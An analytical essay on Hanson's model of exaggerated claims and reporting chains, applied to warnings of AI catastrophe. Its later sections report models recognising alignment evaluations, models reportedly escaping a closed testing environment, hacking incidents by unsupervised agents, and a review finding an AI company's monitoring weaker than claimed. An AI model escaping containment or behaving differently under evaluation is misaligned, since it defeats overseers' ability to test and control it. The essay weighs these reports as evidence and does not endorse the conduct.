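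Another commenter, whom Hanson calls John, complained that Hanson had left improbability out of the attention payoff and then found that improbability made no difference. Hanson answered that he took Yudkowsky to mean that low probability had an effect unrelated to attention. A stronger answer would have been that the logarithm of a disaster's improbability is v·y plus a constant, so an audience that rewards claims by that measure is rewarding magnitude, and the discount is still the same for every size of claim. The discount would increase with the size of the claim only if attention grew faster than this logarithm.

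One such case is attention that grows with the square of the magnitude. This multiplies the claimed magnitude by a constant, so larger claims contain more exaggeration, although John thought it would introduce no bias. With the earlier signal and a coefficient of 0.02 on the square, someone who honestly estimated 1,000 deaths would typically exaggerate about sixfold, and someone who honestly estimated 40 million would exaggerate more than a hundredfold. Listeners would then be right to discount the larger claim much more because of the speaker's incentives.

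A commenter also asked what happens if claimants expect the discount and allow for it. If only the attention payoff depends on what the listener ends up believing, the claimant's best choice stays the same, because the listener takes the same amount off every claim. But if the truth payoff also depends on the listener's final belief, the claimant will add the expected discount to his claim, so the listener will have to subtract more, and the claimant will add that too. No fixed discount can then be stable, and the listener can't use Hanson's formula.

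Yudkowsky's other objection was that extraordinary claims tend to violate qualitative generalisations. Dams and levees make floods less frequent, but people then take fewer precautions, and the rarer floods do so much more damage that average yearly damage rises. A forecast of a very large flood contradicts what residents take to be a rule, because they reason from the absence of such floods since the dam went up rather than from a power law.

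This could just mean that the residents have the wrong prior, which a listener who knew the real frequencies could correct. The objection is more serious for claims with no natural scale. A cup of coffee that violates conservation of angular momentum isn't a larger version of an ordinary cup of coffee, and nearly all of the prior probability is that it never happens. Hanson's model suits claims about how much or how many, but it gives no reason to apply the same discount to claims that something thought impossible has happened, which were Yudkowsky's main examples.

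### What happens along a reporting chain

In the later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers claims that pass through several people, for instance up the levels of an organisation, or from a researcher to a referee, an editor and a reporter. He found that noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The reason is in the truth payoff. A misstatement of a given size costs (z' − z)²/2d², so a person who is less certain loses less by it, and will make larger random errors. The first person's beliefs have variance d², and he adds noise of d²/r. The second person's beliefs therefore have variance d²(1 + 1/r), and the noise he adds is larger in the same proportion. After n reporters the variance is

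d²(1 + 1/r)^n

Even if everyone corrects perfectly for everyone else's wish for attention, the last listener has to subtract v times this variance from the signal.

In Hanson's example, the frequency of disasters is inversely proportional to deaths, and nature sends a signal of one large enough to kill everybody. The signal has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and each of seven reporters adds 10% to the standard deviation, which corresponds to r of about 4.8. He says that the median estimate at the end is about one death. Starting from 8 billion deaths, the medians come out as follows:

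| Reporters | Median estimate of deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million |
| 1 | 13 million |
| 2 | 3.4 million |
| 3 | 670,000 |
| 4 | 93,000 |
| 5 | 8,500 |
| 6 | 470 |
| 7 | 14 |

With the smaller world population of 2007, Hanson's stated assumptions would make the last figure about 12 deaths, and it would take an eighth reporter to bring the median below one. The difference hardly affects his point. His description of the original signal as clear evidence of an unprecedented disaster is more doubtful, since 40 million deaths is fewer than in the Second World War.

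The median exaggerates how much evidence a long chain loses, though Hanson concluded that such chains "seem incapable of communicating extraordinary evidence". Suppose the smallest disaster kills one person. Before any warning, the chance that the next disaster would kill at least 8 billion is 1 in 8 billion. After a warning through seven reporters, it is about 1 in 200,000, or 40,000 times higher. The person who saw the signal would put it at about 1 in 100. The chain destroys most of the evidence, but what survives would still be very strong by everyday standards and might justify sending someone to talk to the original witness.

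Hanson's remedies all reduce the number of people who reinterpret the message. An organisation could remove layers of management. It could also let only the first few levels adapt a claim to its context, and have everyone after them report that Fred's best estimate was a million deaths. Copying Fred's number adds no noise, so if only the first two of the seven reporters used their judgement, the final median would be 3.4 million. Hanson also suggested a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The person who saw the signal would trade on it, anyone with relevant context could trade to correct the price, and everybody else would look at the price. A market on human extinction would have the problem that winners couldn't collect their payouts.

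A commenter pointed out that chains of reports in science are already short, because people can check results for themselves. Molecular biologists use PCR, a technique for copying DNA, every day, so they don't have to trust a series of reports that it works. Hanson agreed that information spreads more easily when many people can generate it with little effort, but said that the most interesting extraordinary claims are rarely of this kind.

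That is true of a warning based on a single observation, but a network can help even in that case. If the message in Hanson's example reached the listener through two separate chains of seven, both starting from the same witness, he could average out part of the reporters' noise, and his median estimate would rise from 14 deaths to about 24,000.

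## Does the maxim count for or against warnings of AI catastrophe?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, used the maxim against people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, saying on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023 that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from hundreds of the podcast's interviews into their premises. They found that Andreessen's argument also relied on a premise he hadn't stated, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary.

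In an essay that June for his firm, a16z, Andreessen asked what would falsify the warnings and how anyone would know that danger was near. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals. He also questioned the motives behind the warnings, suggesting that some builders of AI confess to its dangers to claim credit for its importance, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that AI risk has become an apocalypse cult.

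On the podcast, Andreessen treated the warnings as having a low prior, which is how Yudkowsky reads the maxim. In the essay, he also gave reasons why people would issue them even if they were false, which was Hanson's concern. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Epistemics*, likewise asks for extraordinary evidence from people who claim that existential risk is high or that growth will be very rapid. Past growth rates are an obvious basis for a prior about growth, but it is much less obvious what to use for extinction caused by AI.

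### How improbable is an AI catastrophe beforehand?

Suppose a listener wants to know whether AI will kill everyone within ten years. To reach a probability of 10%, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 110,000 if he starts from one in a million, but only 11 if he starts from 1%.

Andreessen compares the warnings to past panics over electric lighting, cars and radio, and to religious predictions of the end of the world. Such fears have usually proved wrong, though nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Another possible reason to doubt the warnings is that humans have survived roughly 30,000 decades of natural hazards, so the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 10,000 per decade. But nobody had a machine that could outthink people in any of those decades. Deming's counting rule would make the survival record irrelevant for that reason.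 That goes too far, but the record is weak evidence about a new cause of extinction.

*Extraordinary claims*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory site that Yudkowsky helped found, offers a different test. A claim is extraordinary if it contains complexity or precise details that nothing yet supports, or if it violates deep causal generalisations. Deeper generalisations take priority over shallower ones. Global warming might break the rule that summers in some country never exceed 30°C, but that rule is shallower than generalisations about how carbon dioxide behaves, because summer temperatures depend on that behaviour and not the reverse.

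Under this test, extreme consequences and expensive remedies don't lower a claim's prior, since the world isn't arranged for people's convenience. A motive to lie doesn't lower it either. Someone offering to rent out his New York apartment may be running a scam, but owning an apartment in New York is ordinary. The motive makes his word weaker evidence, but ordinary proof of ownership would be enough to confirm his claim.

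Andreessen objects that believers in the danger want restrictions as extreme as military strikes on data centres. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but not to think AI is safe. Arbital makes the same distinction with the example of buying a house in San Francisco. The buyer pays somebody to check the title because millions of dollars are at stake, not because it would be strange for anyone to own a house there.

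The rule about consequences can be reconciled with Hanson's model, in which larger disasters are rarer, because the size of a disaster is most informative when a listener knows little else about it. Once he knows the proposed cause, he should ask what that cause would do. Killing everyone would take AI more steps than killing a million people, so it is less likely, and the listener can consider how likely those extra steps are.

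People disagree about which generalisations apply to AI. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about extinction and looked for the disagreements that didn't depend on any others. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 19% concerned facts about the present or past. Some optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved. Pessimists argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would pursue goals that leave no place for humans, or that the technology would outpace human oversight. Both sides have some experience to draw on, since machines have no inherited urge to dominate and complicated software often does things its designers didn't intend. But neither generalisation is nearly as reliable as the measured behaviour of carbon dioxide.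 It is hard to use either to justify a prior probability of catastrophe as low as one in a million or close to certainty.

A forecast of catastrophe combines several claims. Suppose it requires that within ten years somebody builds a superintelligence, it acquires aims that conflict with human survival, the safeguards fail, and it then manages to kill everyone. If each step has a 10% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. At 50% each, it is about 6%, and at 56% each, about 10%. So counting the steps isn't enough to show that the forecast is extraordinary. There are also other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make biological weapons, and these add to the total probability.

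Hanson does not seem to have applied his 2007 argument to warnings about AI. In *AI Risk, Again*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he instead questioned the scenario itself. He argued that the story in which one AI suddenly improves itself far beyond its rivals and turns on its owners before they notice requires many unlikely assumptions. He thought it more likely that many organisations would supply competing AIs, and that law and competition would push them to make those AIs behave acceptably. This is a good objection to that story, but a weaker one to the broader claim that AI will somehow cause a catastrophe, which doesn't need all of those assumptions.

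The claim that superhuman AI will be safe is also a conjunction. If twenty developers each had a 99% chance of keeping their systems under control for a decade, and these chances were independent, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would fail. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his view, the AI researcher Yann LeCun answers that such failures would be recoverable, because AI will improve gradually and good systems can be used against rogue ones. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy replies that existential risks allow no second chance. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software with no bugs for a century or more. Even if he is right that nobody can guarantee safety, it doesn't follow that disaster is likely.

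Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Andreessen says flatly that AI will not destroy the world. Anyone that confident in either direction needs very strong evidence, much stronger than someone who puts the chance at 10%.

### Who would give these warnings if they were false?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on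 overseeing AI systems, added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

Coxon's statement is mainly about what his colleagues believe, and listeners have good reason to accept it. He had worked with them, they could easily have contradicted him, and several senior ones publicly agreed with him. How strongly their belief suggests that the danger is real is a separate question, and depends on how often people in their position would come to believe such a thing if the danger were negligible.

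Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks the companies' employees are sincere but wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guessed that the companies pursue dangerous AI agents because of a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that talking to sources connected to the companies had increasingly convinced him that a commitment to such ideas drives much of their behaviour. Hanson's false-claim rate includes sincere errors like these.

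Others suspected marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. A frightening product sounds powerful, and critics also say the leading companies want regulation that would protect them from competitors. But a company that wanted to advertise its power had little to gain from an employee saying that it didn't know how to control what it was building. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the company's safety tests and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Newport responded by suggesting that Congress step in.

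Coxon also gave up money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that this shields him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's share sale while telling others not to. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he means what he says. He got enormous attention, but he could hardly have counted on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas a similar resignation from Anthropic in February reached about one million in its first 48 hours.

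The bigger problem with the employees' testimony is that people who already think AI could kill everyone are more likely to take jobs trying to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of alignment researchers would give such warnings if the danger were serious, and 60% would if it were negligible. One researcher's warning would then multiply the odds of serious danger by only 1.5. If the senior staff have seen more of the unreleased models, their greater concern is some evidence of danger. But they may also have joined earlier, when fewer people without strong views about AI risk wanted these jobs.

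Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, is a better witness in this respect. He had thought general AI was decades away, but he shortened his estimate and left Google in 2023 to speak freely. His warning is harder to explain by selection because he changed his mind and gave up a position to give it. He has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports. LeCun also calls all such figures guesses, and he thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Since informed people disagree this much, knowing a lot about AI evidently doesn't determine the answer.

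Adding up the warnings doesn't help much, because the people giving them read the same arguments and often work together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Their signatures count for far less than 1,100 independent opinions would, and a listener can't tell how common their view is without knowing how many colleagues declined to sign. A poll of all staff, including those who work on ordinary products, would be more informative.

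News coverage also selects which warnings people hear. Lichtenberg draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a claim can come to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, and most listeners would have heard of whichever warning spread furthest, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

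Many people also have reasons to play the danger down. Investors want the companies to build quickly, and employees who speak out can damage their company, their careers and their reputation for good sense. Coxon says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If so, their public estimates of the danger are lower than what they believe.

Those who deny the danger have similar incentives. Andreessen's firm makes money if AI companies grow without much regulation, and LeCun has founded an AI company of his own. An investor in AI would probably call it safe whether or not it was, so an investor's assurance is weak evidence too. Newport counts himself among computer scientists with no formal connection to Silicon Valley, so he lacks that motive, but a writer can win readers by attacking the companies, just as a former employee can by warning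 about them. Andreessen himself wrote that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that their arguments should be considered on their merits.

### Evidence that depends less on who is speaking

Some of what insiders say can be checked. Coxon told Axios that models knowing when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This confirms the kind of behaviour Coxon described, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

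Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis also has a partial answer. On the same podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would escape its developers' control by exploiting security holes. In July 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. Newport points out that the agents involved in last summer's hacking incidents had hacking tools, few restrictions and no supervision for long periods. So the incidents are good evidence that models can break out, but much weaker evidence that they would do so in ordinary use. He also cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. It found no high-severity incidents, which is reassuring about coding agents but not about the kind of agent he thinks is dangerous. Andreessen also argued that AI can't be a threat because it isn't alive. The escapes weaken that argument,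 since a program that keeps trying things until it reaches its target can do damage whether or not it wants anything.

El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people should be more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future because no system had yet shown sustained self-improvement. Sixty years had passed since the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. But if self-improvement only takes off once machines are about as good at AI research as people are, we should expect to have seen none for most of that time whether or not the warnings are right, so its absence over those years is weak evidence against them.

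His picture of progress coming only from human researchers is also out of date. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so it is not the runaway process Good described. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has a stake in the result.

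On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", and an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed it with further computer checks in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis". Anthropic was about to sell shares and had strong reason to exaggerate what its AI could do, but nobody had to trust the company, because the checks had reduced the chance of a false proof getting through to almost nothing.

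The check doesn't show how much of the proof was Claude's work. For that, people still rely on Alpöge's account. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hanson's original argument works well here, because a mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis by himself would be very unlikely to give a computer program most of the credit.

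The proof makes it harder to believe Newport's claim that superintelligence, if possible at all, is many key innovations away. In terms of the four steps above, it raises the probability that somebody will build such a system. It gives almost no evidence about what the system would aim for or whether people could control it.

An outside review gives some evidence about control. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR examined this claim in October 2026, in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was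 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review is still testimony, but METR was judging someone else's claim and had seen evidence the public had not. Its conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve, because it depends mainly on what those models couldn't do. Alpöge released Claude's proof a month later.
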